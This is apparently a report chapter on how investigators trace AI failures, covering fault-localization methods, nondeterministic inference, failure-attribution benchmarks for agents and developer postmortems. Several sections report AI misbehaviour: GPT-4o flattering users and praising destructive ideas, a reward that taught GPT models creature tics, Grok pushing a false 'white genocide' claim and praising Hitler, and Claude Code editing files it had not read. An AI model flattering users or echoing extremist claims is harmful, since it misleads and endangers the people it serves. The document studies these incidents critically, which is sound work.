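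Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002), in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, tried the algorithm on the Mozilla web browser, which crashed after 95 user actions. In 139 automated test runs, the algorithm reduced the sequence to three actions and 896 lines of a web page's code to the one line that caused the crash. Cleve and Zeller's *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing* (2000) also uses the algorithm to search through changes to a program's code. This helps when two updates cause a failure only in combination, since bisection would identify just the later one.

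### Ranking the suspects

Spectrum-based localization requires records of which requests failed and which components each request used. Ge, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Introducing the Failure?*, list several formulas for turning those records into a "suspiciousness" score. One common choice is the Ochiai formula:

score = a / √((a + b) × (a + c))

Here *a* is the number of failed requests that used the component, *b* is the number of failed requests that did not use it, and *c* is the number of successful requests that used it. The score ranges from 0, for a component that no failed request used, to 1, for a component that every failed request and no successful request used.

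In an invented example, 20 of 100 requests to a chatbot failed. Server pool L, one of several groups of machines that run the model, handled 18 of the failures and 7 of the successes. Its score is 18/√(20 × 25), or about 0.80. Political questions made up 10 of the failures and 40 of the successes, so their score is 10/√(20 × 50), or about 0.32.

| Component or feature | Failures (of 20) | Successes (of 80) | Failure rate when present | Failure rate when absent | Ochiai score |
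|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server pool L | 18 | 7 | 72% | 3% | 0.80 |
| Political topic | 10 | 40 | 20% | 20% | 0.32 |
| The model's weights | 20 | 80 | 20% | (never absent) | 0.45 |

The political topic's score of 0.32 is not evidence against it, because political and nonpolitical questions fail equally often. Someone who collected only the failures might suspect censorship because half of them concerned politics, without knowing that half of the successes did too. The weights score 0.45 only because every request uses them. The scores are therefore useful for ranking suspects, but an investigator should also compare failure rates with and without each one.

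Even pool L's high score is only a correlation. L might handle all the longest conversations or serve everyone with an outdated version of the app, and either could be causing the failures. L also can't explain the two failures that happened elsewhere. An engineer could test whether L is at fault by sending the same requests through L and through another pool. *CARE* (2026), which describes a system for improving customer-service agents, takes this approach. Where feasible, its designers rerun a failed case while varying the model, instructions and tools independently, and they keep the label "unknown" when they can't isolate a cause.

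### Why language models are hard to test this way

All three methods need a test that clearly separates success from failure. They also work best when runs are repeatable, components are visible and there is only one fault. Language models fit all of these assumptions poorly, and ordinary software sometimes violates them too. For instance, a program that runs several tasks at once may crash only when it switches between them in a particular order. *An introduction to Delta Debugging* describes how engineers handled this by combining delta debugging with DejaVu, a tool that makes Java programs repeat the same order on every run.

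A crash is easy to recognize, but "the chatbot has become less helpful" is too vague to test. Before starting, the investigator has to write a rule for what counts as a failure, such as any reply that omits a boiling time. If another language model applies the rule, its mistakes will look like changes in the chatbot.

Repeatability is a less obvious problem. Developers can remove the randomness from sampling by setting a model's temperature to zero, so that the program always picks the most probable token. Identical prompts should then produce identical answers, but they often don't. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces most of this variation to how busy the server is.

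Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can affect the result. A typical program calculates 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1, but calculates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0 because the 0.1 disappears when the computer rounds the first sum. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the software divides and orders its sums. The number of other people using the service can therefore slightly change the probabilities for one user's answer. If two tokens are almost equally probable, that small change can switch which one is more probable, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

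Thinking Machines, an AI company, sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open-weight Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When the company rewrote the relevant operations so that batch size no longer affected the order of the sums, all 1,000 answers were identical. The rewritten operations were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, they increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 55, or to 42 after some improvement.

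Investigators therefore have to compare rates instead of single answers, which makes every method slower. Suppose, as in the earlier sampling example, that faulty versions of the chatbot refuse the bean question 30% of the time and sound versions never refuse it. A faulty version may answer every time it is tested, and investigators would then mistake it for a sound one. If a six-step bisection tests a faulty version at every step, with ten tries per version, the chance of at least one wrong turn is about 16%. With 20 tries, it falls to about 0.5%.

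Outsiders also can't see most of the components. They rarely know which server pool handled a request or whether a filter intervened. Developers can see those things, but spectrum-based localization won't help them find a learned behavior inside the model, because successful and failed requests use the same weights.

Scores can also mislead when there are multiple faults. If two components each cause a different 10 of the 20 failures and neither appears in any successful request, each scores 10/√(20 × 10), or about 0.71. That is lower than pool L's score, even though each component is entirely responsible for its 10 failures. Faults do overlap in practice, as they did in the decline of Claude Code in 2026, which had three causes, and in Anthropic's routing and compiler faults of 2025.

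### What people do with a list of suspects

Even perfect fault localization might not help anyone understand a failure. In *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?*, Parnin and Orso (2011) gave graduate students faulty versions of the game Tetris and of NanoXML, a library that reads structured text files. Some students had a tool that ranked lines of code by how likely they seemed to contain the fault, while others used ordinary debugging software. Among the ten strongest of the 24 students in the main experiment, those with the tool repaired Tetris in just under 9 minutes on average, while those without it took about 14 and a half minutes. The tool made no significant difference on NanoXML, the harder task.

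Parnin and Orso then moved the faulty line up or down the list for some of ten new participants. It dropped from 7th place to 35th in Tetris and rose from 83rd to 16th in NanoXML, but neither change significantly affected how long people took. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The click records are more informative. Of the ten students in the main experiment who opened the faulty line from the list, only one stopped using the tool then. The others continued for another ten minutes on average, apparently because seeing the line wasn't enough for them to understand what was wrong with it.

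The study used students, small programs and a ranking method from the early 2000s, so its timings are weak evidence about current tools. But a journalist who learns that a filter caused the failure is in much the same position as those nine students, and still has to find out what the filter did and why.

### Finding where an AI agent went wrong

Researchers now use language models to locate failures in AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps, often with tools and sometimes in teams. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. For each failure, three experts identified the agent responsible and the decisive error, defined as the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success. Each expert spent 23 to 31 hours on the work and was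 initially unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

Zhang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to find the same errors. It identified the agent most accurately when it read the whole log at once (53.5% correct) and the step most accurately when it read one step at a time (14.2%). Random guessing would have averaged about 21% for the agent and 12% for the step, so its best score on the step was barely better than chance. They also tried a form of bisection, in which the model repeatedly chose the half of the log that contained the mistake, and its accuracy was usually between those of the other two methods.

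Results have since improved a great deal. The best score on the full benchmark comes from *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which maps how each step uses information from earlier ones before choosing the agent and step at fault. It identifies the right agent in 72.3% of cases and the right step in 52.7%. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports almost the same figures, 72.3% and 50.0%.

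Some 2026 scores are much higher, but they come from artificial failures. In Who&When Pro, a successor to the original benchmark, researchers inserted errors into runs at known steps. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a small ranking program that found the inserted error 90.9% of the time. On natural failures from another benchmark, the same approach found the decisive step only 27.1% of the time. Long logs are also difficult. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) contains 1,140 natural failures that average 156 steps, and *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) achieved a best result of 23.6% on it.

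| Failures | Reported by | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When (natural) | Zhang and colleagues | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When (natural) | Deng and colleagues | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Who&When Pro, 300 runs (inserted) | Deng and colleagues | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| Who&When Pro, 6,257 runs (inserted) | Duan and colleagues | – | 90.9% |
| LongRCA Bench (natural, long) | Luo and colleagues | 52.3% | 23.6% |

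Inserted errors may be easy to find because they look out of place. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) tested this with a simple classifier that read the reasoning at each step in isolation. In the two agent systems that record their reasoning, it picked the faulty step in 95% to 100% of runs. Such a classifier has learned to recognize the style of inserted errors, which won't help it find natural ones.

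A judge can also name the right agent by luck, since a team has only a few members. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.8% of failures on the longer Who&When logs but the right step in only 6.9%. The paper concludes that a judge "often blames the right agent for the wrong reason."

A misleading log can cause such mistakes. Ge and colleagues describe a run in which a badly worded web search misdirected the whole team. The language model that judged the run wrongly attributed the failure to a later step, where an agent tried to read a file, because the log there contained "Error" and "file not found". Ge and colleagues' method reruns the failed task several times and calculates which actions recur in failures, much like the ranking of server pools above. It found the responsible action in 29.35% of the Who&When cases.

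The most relevant experiment for outsiders is in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which measured the effect of hiding parts of the record. The researchers collected 220 failures from three agent systems, with complete logs of what each agent received and produced. Given everything, including the correct answer to the task, their standard method identified the step at fault in 30% of cases. Without the agents' inputs and the description of the system, it did so in 17%. Its accuracy in identifying the responsible agent fell from 66% to 54%. The researchers also judged that in at least 21% of the original Who&When cases, which record only outputs, even a developer couldn't reliably determine the cause.

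Fault localization is difficult partly because investigators who agree on every event in the log can still blame different components, depending on their rule for assigning responsibility. Suppose one agent invents a fact, and a second agent whose job is to check facts lets it through. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, the decisive error is the invention, because it came first and correcting it would have prevented the failure. Chen and colleagues would instead choose the failed check, because the agents could still have recovered until then.

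These methods can be useful even when many of their individual verdicts are wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that each of their methods attributed the most failures in one system to the same agent as the human experts did. Deng and colleagues revised an agent's written instructions with and without their diagnoses, and its accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher with them. An outsider with a hundred logs should therefore trust the overall pattern more than the explanation of any one failure.

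### What outsiders can change

Most outsiders have no logs, but they can often replace one part of the system and see whether the behavior changes. They might send the same question through the company's API, the interface that programmers use to reach a model without the consumer app. They can also try another region, account or model version. If a developer has released a model's weights, several companies may offer the model, and outsiders can compare how it behaves on each company's service.

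| Change | Where to look if the behavior changes | What else may have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Client (app or API) | System prompt, filters, harness | Model version, temperature, reasoning effort |
| Region | Regional rules, routing, server pools | Language, app version |
| Account | Trials on some users, memory, subscription level | Earlier conversations |
| Provider of the same weights | Serving stack, filters, added instructions | Compressed weights, default settings |
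| Model version | Weights | A system prompt or filter released with it |

The last column matters because these substitutions are cruder than the ones an engineer can make. Switching from the app to the API removes several layers at once, so a change in behavior narrows the search but doesn't identify which layer is responsible. Suppose the app refuses the bean question in 18 of 20 tries and the API refuses it in 1 of 20. That difference is very unlikely to be chance, and if both use the same model version, the cause is probably something the app adds. The DeepSeek users who independently ran R1's weights reasoned the same way when the refusals disappeared.

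If an outsider runs all the app tests on Monday and all the API tests on Thursday, an update on Wednesday could produce the whole difference between the results. Alternating between the two avoids this. It also helps to test combinations of region and client. If the refusals disappear when the outsider changes either one, the cause may be a filter that operates only in that region's version of the app. If every substitution leaves the refusals in place, the weights become a more likely cause, though a company could apply the same filter everywhere.

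Finding the component doesn't show what anyone intended. If pool L turned out to be causing refusals, it might have a damaged copy of the weights, a newer model that had learned to refuse too much, or a stricter filter that the company installed to satisfy a regulator. L could score 0.80 in all three cases, so the score has a likelihood ratio of about 1 between any two of them. An experiment that changed one consideration in the model's prompt might reveal the model's motives, but it wouldn't reveal the company's intentions. But an outsider who knows that the refusals come from L and began with a particular update can ask the company who approved that update, what it was for, and what its tests showed.

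## Developers' postmortems and public explanations

Companies sometimes explain an AI's misbehavior in a postmortem, a written account of an incident's timeline, causes and fixes. A postmortem can contain facts that no outsider could discover, such as which answers training rewarded. But the company decides what to leave out, and it has an interest in what readers blame.

### How engineers write postmortems

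Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter on running large services, describes a widely used method. Teams decide in advance which events require a postmortem, such as any loss of data or a problem that people had to discover themselves because monitoring failed. They then record the impact, what they did to limit it, the causes and the follow-up work. Senior engineers review the draft, checking, for example, whether the team saved the key data and investigated the cause deeply enough. For outsiders, the timeline is often the most useful part, because a dated list of changes can rule out any made after the problem began.

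Google's postmortems are also blameless, meaning the writers assume everyone involved had good intentions and acted sensibly on the information they had. Google does this because engineers who expect punishment tend to hide problems. The assumption does little harm for a server outage, but it makes a postmortem less useful to someone who wants to know whether a company chose a behavior.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed a method called CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) that avoids searching for a single root cause. *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, says that people who look for a root cause usually stop at an operator's mistake or a technical failure. They fix that and later have the same accident, because they never changed whatever led to the mistake.

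The notes apply CAST to the crash of Comair Flight 5191 in Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006. The pilots took off from runway 26, which was too short for their aircraft, instead of runway 22. "Pilot error" would be a true explanation, since nothing on the plane had failed. An analyst using CAST also examines what each person or organization was responsible for, what they did that was unsafe, what they believed, and why their actions made sense to them at the time. The pilots trusted an airport chart that no longer matched the taxi route. The airport had faxed a notice to Comair, but the airline's procedures didn't put it in the crew's flight papers. The only controller on duty was short of sleep and cleared the flight for takeoff without checking which runway it had reached. The guidance to have two controllers working was only verbal, and the control tower's managers treated it as a preference.

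Walsh and Schulker (2025), in *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems*, reviewed 100 AI incidents and used CAST on one of them. A health system used an algorithm to score patients for an extra-care program and automatically enrolled everyone above the 97th percentile. The Black patients enrolled were significantly sicker than white patients with the same score. Engineers had trained the algorithm to predict insurance costs as a stand-in for medical need, but some groups use less care than they need. The engineers had no better measure, the administrators approved a model they couldn't inspect, and the doctors trusted it. None of them received feedback on how well it was choosing patients. Calling the algorithm biased would be accurate, but it would leave out that people chose the training target without intending the disparity.

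Investigators have also used CAST on the Boeing 737 Max and the Fukushima nuclear disaster, according to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), which recommends it for serious incidents involving the most capable AI systems. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) calls incident analysis "nascent" in AI safety. CAST has the same weakness as blameless review, since investigators using it are supposed to assume that nobody comes to work to do a bad job. Outsiders can ask CAST's questions without making that assumption, but they usually need the company to answer them. Pittaras and McGregor had to infer likely causes from public reports for *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (2022), where they noted that outsiders seldom know the exact causes of AI incidents.

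### Anthropic's three overlapping bugs

In August 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had worsened, and some suspected Anthropic of saving money on computing. On September 17, Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) attributed the decline to three infrastructure bugs.

The first bug began on August 5, when Anthropic's router mistakenly sent some ordinary requests to servers being prepared for conversations of up to a million tokens. At first this affected about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, engineers changed how they spread work across servers, which misrouted many more requests. In the worst hour of August 31, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). The routing was "sticky", so once a request reached the wrong server, the user's later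 messages usually went there too. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted.

The second bug began on August 25, when Anthropic misconfigured its servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The software occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some people who wrote in English received Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an answer, and others received code with obvious syntax errors.

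The third bug was in the code that chooses each token. Before sampling, the software narrows the options to the most probable tokens, and Anthropic used a fast, approximate method that was supposed to make mistakes only among the least probable ones. Separately, some operations used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so they could rank different tokens highest, and the software sometimes dropped the most probable one. Engineers added a workaround for this in December 2024. In August 2025 they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying problem. Removing it exposed a fault in the approximate method, which sometimes returned completely wrong candidates, depending on the batch size, on unrelated operations that ran before or after it, and on whether debugging tools were on.

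Anthropic gave several reasons for taking weeks to find the bugs. Its tests didn't detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. Each bug also had different symptoms and affected different platforms at different rates, so the complaints seemed to contradict one another. When complaints increased on August 29, nobody immediately connected them to that day's routine change. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows how its understanding developed. On September 9, Anthropic announced that it had fixed two bugs and was still investigating complaints about another model, Opus 4.1. Three days later, it found that the second bug had also affected Opus 3.

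Outsiders could check some of this account. Customers with dated logs could look for stray Thai characters after August 25. They could also compare platforms, because Anthropic said misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Anthropic also published code that reproduces the compiler fault behind the third bug. Running it could confirm that the fault exists, but not how often it spoiled Claude's answers.

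The percentages rest on Anthropic's word, as does its denial that it ever makes Claude worse to cope with heavy use or busy hours, but outsiders can partly test the denial. If the company were cutting quality to cope with demand, answers should get worse at busy hours, whereas the three bugs should produce sudden declines on particular dates.

Anthropic did not explain why ordinary requests received worse answers on the long-conversation servers. In *Anthropic full postmortem*, Kellogg (2025) guessed that those servers ran a differently trained model, and complained that the published details felt like a bare minimum and that users were owed more. If the guess is right, the router that sent ordinary requests to those servers was faulty, but the model running on them worked as intended.

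### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's explanation of its models' goblin metaphors relies more on comparisons than on a timeline of faults. The company first measured the habit in November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" asked to include the word in a check of verbal tics. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since GPT-5.1's launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. The increase didn't seem alarming until GPT-5.4, when use of the words rose again and analysts compared ChatGPT's personality settings.

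The "Nerdy" setting produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. All other settings together produced 97.5% of responses and 33.3% of mentions. The ratio of the two rates is therefore

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) = 26.7 / 0.342 ≈ 78

Goblins were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as elsewhere. That alone doesn't show that training was responsible, because people who choose a nerdy chatbot may ask more questions about fantasy games. OpenAI's next comparison avoids this problem by using answers that the model gave to the same tasks during training. OpenAI checked how the reward for nerdiness had scored answers with creature words and answers without them. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward tended to be higher for answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin".

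How impressive 76.2% is depends on the number of datasets, which must be at least 21, with 16 favoring the creatures. If each dataset were equally likely to lean either way, 16 or more of 21 would favor the creatures only about 1.3% of the time. With more datasets, the same percentage would be even less likely to arise by chance. This calculation assumes that the datasets are independent, which they may not be.

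The model received this reward only when it was using the Nerdy prompt, but its mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. OpenAI attributes this to later training on the model's own answers, including ones that mentioned goblins. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. This makes the explanation plausible, but OpenAI did not report training a model without the reused answers, which would have tested it directly.

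The prompt for OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, was public, and Willison (2026) quoted its ban on mentioning goblins the day before OpenAI explained it. Random Chaos' *OpenAI's Codex system prompt bans GPT-5.5 from mentioning goblins* reports that prompts for earlier models in the same file had no such line, which suggested that OpenAI was suppressing something new. OpenAI then published a command that starts Codex without the ban. If the model mentions goblins again when people run it, the habit is probably in the weights. Outsiders still have to take OpenAI's word for how it got there, since they can't examine the reward or the training data.

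OpenAI says it removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but too late for GPT-5.5. If this account is right, models trained after those changes should mention goblins less often, even without an instruction to avoid them.

### GPT-4o's flattery

In April 2025, OpenAI's decision to release an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, made a learned behavior a public problem. The rollout finished on April 25, and users found that the model praised almost any idea, including destructive ones, as VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

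OpenAI published two explanations of GPT‑4o's sycophancy. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" from users. Willison (2025) criticized that post as "relatively thin" but compared the second, published on May 2, to a good postmortem of an outage.

The second post, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes an update that combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

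OpenAI also disclosed that some of its expert testers had said before the launch that the model felt slightly off. The company launched the update anyway because its standard tests looked good and users in a small trial liked the new version. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

The flattery was learned behavior, but adding the new reward and launching the model were deliberate decisions. Whether OpenAI foresaw the flattery depends on what testers told the people who approved the launch. According to the company, some testers were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. An internal message warning that the model flattered people would change the answer considerably, but only OpenAI could produce one. Someone using CAST would also ask why no launch test measured sycophancy, when staff had discussed the risk for some time and the Model Spec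 discourages it. OpenAI said its research on related problems was not yet part of the launch process.

Users could see that the flattery appeared with the update and faded after OpenAI withdrew it. But restoring the old model reversed every change at once, so it couldn't show which one caused the flattery. OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and said that user feedback had "likely" amplified the problem. Testing the explanation would require retraining the model without the new reward, and OpenAI reported no such experiment.

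### xAI's explanations of Grok

On May 14, 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, started answering unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that one person who asked about a baseball pitcher's pay got a reply that didn't mention baseball. There is no evidence that South Africa has sponsored or organized killings of white farmers.

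xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The person had circumvented the company's review process. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts and to monitor its answers around the clock. As VentureBeat pointed out, xAI did not name anyone, show exactly what had changed or explain how the change got past review.

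The behavior supports the claim that the prompt was responsible. An inserted instruction could easily make a chatbot start raising one subject in unrelated conversations overnight, whereas a learned behavior would be unlikely to appear that suddenly without a new model. But outsiders had no way to check the most important part of the explanation, that the change was "unauthorized". The change was deliberate whether or not an employee acted alone, but it was policy only if someone with authority over Grok requested it. Grok's statement to users that a "rogue employee" had made the change adds no evidence, because a chatbot has no independent information about who edited its prompt.

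xAI had given a similar explanation in February. As Czopek recounts, users had discovered that Grok was under instructions to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, blamed an employee who "thought it would help" and said that Musk was not involved. Both changes concerned subjects on which Musk had a personal stake or had spoken publicly, so the pattern is a reason to ask who requested them. It doesn't show that Musk or any other executive did. Weak controls, together with employees who guessed at what their employer wanted, could produce the same pattern.

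By July, the published prompts gave outsiders more evidence. Over the July 4 weekend, xAI added an instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect." On July 8, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI said that a software update had accidentally restored a set of retired instructions, in a statement quoted at length in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 and remained in place for 16 hours.

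xAI said it had run experiments, including removing parts of Grok's instructions, and found that certain lines made Grok echo extremist posts. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct." The others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, reply "just like a human" and keep the exchange engaging.

The timing fits, because sixteen hours after 11 p.m. is 3 p.m. Pacific time (6 p.m. Eastern), about when Czopek reports that Grok began disowning its earlier posts. Posts on X are dated, so outsiders could search for similar ones from before the update. If they found many, the retired instructions could not be the whole cause.

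Even if xAI's account is accurate, a bug was only part of what happened. An infrastructure bug brought the instructions back, but somebody had originally written them on purpose. The new line about politically incorrect claims was current policy and was not among the lines xAI blamed.

Musk offered different explanations. On July 9 he said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts." According to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025), he wrote on July 12 that he had spent hours on the system prompt but that "too much garbage" was coming from the foundation model, meaning the underlying model and what it had learned. All of these explanations could be true at once, since an instruction to match the tone of hateful posts is more dangerous when a model is too compliant and has learned from similar material. But deleting the old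 instructions would fix only one of the problems.

### Judging a developer's account

Exact dates and mechanisms make an account more credible because they give critics more chances to prove it wrong, but they count for much less when outsiders can't check them. xAI gave the time of the May change to the quarter hour, but only xAI had the records. Anthropic took a greater risk when it said its misrouting bug had left Google's customers almost entirely unaffected, because those customers could have contradicted it.

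In the earlier example, a company's announcement of a bug was only about 1.6 times as likely if the bug was real as if the company was concealing a policy. Suppose the company also makes a prediction that has a 90% chance of coming true if its account is accurate and a 15% chance if it isn't. If outsiders test the prediction and it succeeds, the ratio rises sixfold, to about 9.5. This works only if the rival explanation doesn't make the same prediction. Codex should start mentioning goblins again when someone removes the ban, whether the habit came from the Nerdy reward or from something else in training, so a successful test would be little evidence of its origin.

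A fix can be good evidence too, depending on how much the developer changed at once.

| Problem | What the developer did | What an improvement would show |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's misrouted requests | Corrected the router | Misrouting was the cause, if only the affected requests improved |
| Sonnet 4's choice of tokens | Withdrew the code as a precaution, without reproducing the fault | Something in that code may have mattered |
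| Goblins in Codex | Told the model to avoid them | The instruction suppresses the habit |
| GPT-4o's flattery | Restored the previous model | Something in the update was responsible |
| Grok's antisemitic posts | Removed the retired code and restructured the whole system | Something in the old system contributed |

Admissions that embarrass a company are often believable, but their value as evidence depends on what critics suspected. OpenAI volunteered that it had launched GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts, which made it look worse than its first post had, and it is hard to see why it would invent that. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that Anthropic admitted its problems had gone unnoticed for too long. That was embarrassing, but less so than confessing to the secret cost-cutting that some customers suspected. xAI's explanation, which blamed an unnamed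 employee, was also somewhat embarrassing, but it cleared everyone in charge.

Independent evidence can both confirm a developer's account and add to it. In InfoQ's report, the programmer Mike Hearn noted that Anthropic's published code for the compiler fault only printed results and was not an automated test. He took this as a sign that the company lacked such tests and relied on broader evaluations of the model instead. Anthropic had not listed a lack of such tests among its failings.

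Comparing a company's successive statements also helps. Anthropic's list of bugs grew and OpenAI's second post filled gaps in its first, which is normal as an investigation continues. Within a few days, xAI and Musk gave explanations that involved different layers of the system, so at least one was incomplete.

### What a true account can leave out

In its first post about GPT-4o, OpenAI attributed the model's flattery to user feedback and did not mention that testers had raised doubts before the launch. Everything in the post could be true, but it left out the previous step in the causal chain, a decision by people who had been warned. Companies can usually find a true cause that comes later in the chain than their own most awkward decision, which is a good reason to take CAST's objection to root causes seriously.

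A company's choice of statistics can have a similar effect. A bug that affects 0.8% of requests sounds trivial, but if each request carried an independent 0.8% risk, someone who sent 100 of them would have a 55% chance of at least one bad answer. Anthropic's sticky routing meant the risks were not independent, so fewer people would have been affected than this calculation suggests, but those people would have received many more bad answers. The 30% figure for Claude Code users includes everyone with at least one misrouted message, whether they had one or fifty.

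Denials need equally careful reading. Anthropic denied reducing model quality because of demand, time of day or server load, but it didn't rule out doing so for other reasons. The company later lowered reasoning effort in Claude Code to make responses faster, as it acknowledges in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. This doesn't contradict the denial, but it might surprise a customer who remembered a broader promise.

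Companies also choose which incidents to explain. In a passage that Willison quotes, Anthropic wrote that it doesn't typically share so much technical detail about its infrastructure. If companies are more willing to explain bugs than unpopular policies, bugs will be overrepresented in published postmortems, and readers who base their priors on those postmortems will believe the next one too readily. Outsiders can partly correct for this by keeping their own list of incidents, including those that no company explained.

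## Watching deployed systems from outside

Outsiders who record a system's behavior over time can investigate incidents that its developer never explains and check the explanations the developer does give. Users had unusually good records for a dispute over Claude Code in the spring of 2026, because the program saves a transcript of every session on the user's computer.

In early April, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, complained on the code-sharing site GitHub that nobody could trust Claude with complex engineering any more. Every senior engineer on her team had a similar story, according to TechRadar's *'Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks'*. Her evidence came from the logs of programmer Ben Vanik, who also posted the analysis as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026). The analysis covers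 6,852 session files from January 30 to April 1, containing 234,760 tool calls (actions such as opening or changing a file) and 17,871 blocks of the model's reasoning.

Vanik had Claude write the analysis, and some readers doubted that a supposedly broken model could diagnose itself. That doubt is fair for the report's theories about causes, but it matters less for the counts, which anyone with the files could repeat.

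### What the logs showed

| Measure | Jan 30 – Feb 12 | Feb 13 – Mar 7 | Mar 8 – 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Visible self-corrections per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
| Interruptions by the user per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

Claude was changing code with much less research, and Vanik was stopping it more often. His report links this to a change in what users could see. Until March 4, the transcripts included all of Claude's reasoning. Anthropic then began hiding it, and by March 12 none was visible. He notes that users complained on March 8, the day the hidden share passed 50%. In a discussion of the complaint, Vanik said that Anthropic had reduced Claude's reasoning and hidden it so that nobody would notice.

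Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied under the username bcherny that hiding the text changed only the display, not how much Claude reasoned. He said local transcripts no longer contained the reasoning, so a model's analysis of them might wrongly show that there had been none.

Cherny's objection doesn't explain the first two rows of the table, which count tool calls, because the transcripts kept recording those. It also doesn't explain why reasoning got shorter before March 5, when all the text was still visible. According to Vanik's report, the median length of a reasoning block fell from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 by the end of the month.

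But Cherny was probably right that hiding the text did not reduce the reasoning. Each block carries a coded "signature", and in 7,146 blocks that still had their text, signature length correlated with reasoning length at 0.97. Vanik's report uses this correlation to estimate the length of the hidden blocks. The estimated median was about 560 characters in the first days of March and about 600 once Anthropic had hidden everything. If the estimates are sound, reasoning had fallen sharply before the hiding began and did not fall further afterwards.

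The weekly figures for files read per edit also point to an earlier cause. The ratio was 5.2 in the week of February 9, 2.8 the following week and 2.2 in the week of March 9. Cherny identified a change that fits better. On February 9, Claude Code adopted a new model, Opus 4.6, with "adaptive thinking", which lets the model decide how long to reason on each turn. Anthropic chose that setting, but the model also had new weights and could have learned to read fewer files. Because the setting and the weights arrived together, outsiders can't use dates to separate their effects.

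Vanik also changed how he worked, going from one to three sessions at a time in February to five to ten or more in March, across ten projects. He typed about as many prompts in March as in February (5,701 against 5,608), but requests to the model rose from 1,498 to 119,341. His report attributes part of the increase to the added sessions and projects and part to Claude's repeated failures. New projects might need a different amount of reading, and a person supervising ten sessions might interrupt more. The ratio had also changed sharply before anyone complained, falling from 21.8 in the last days of January to 6.3 a week later.

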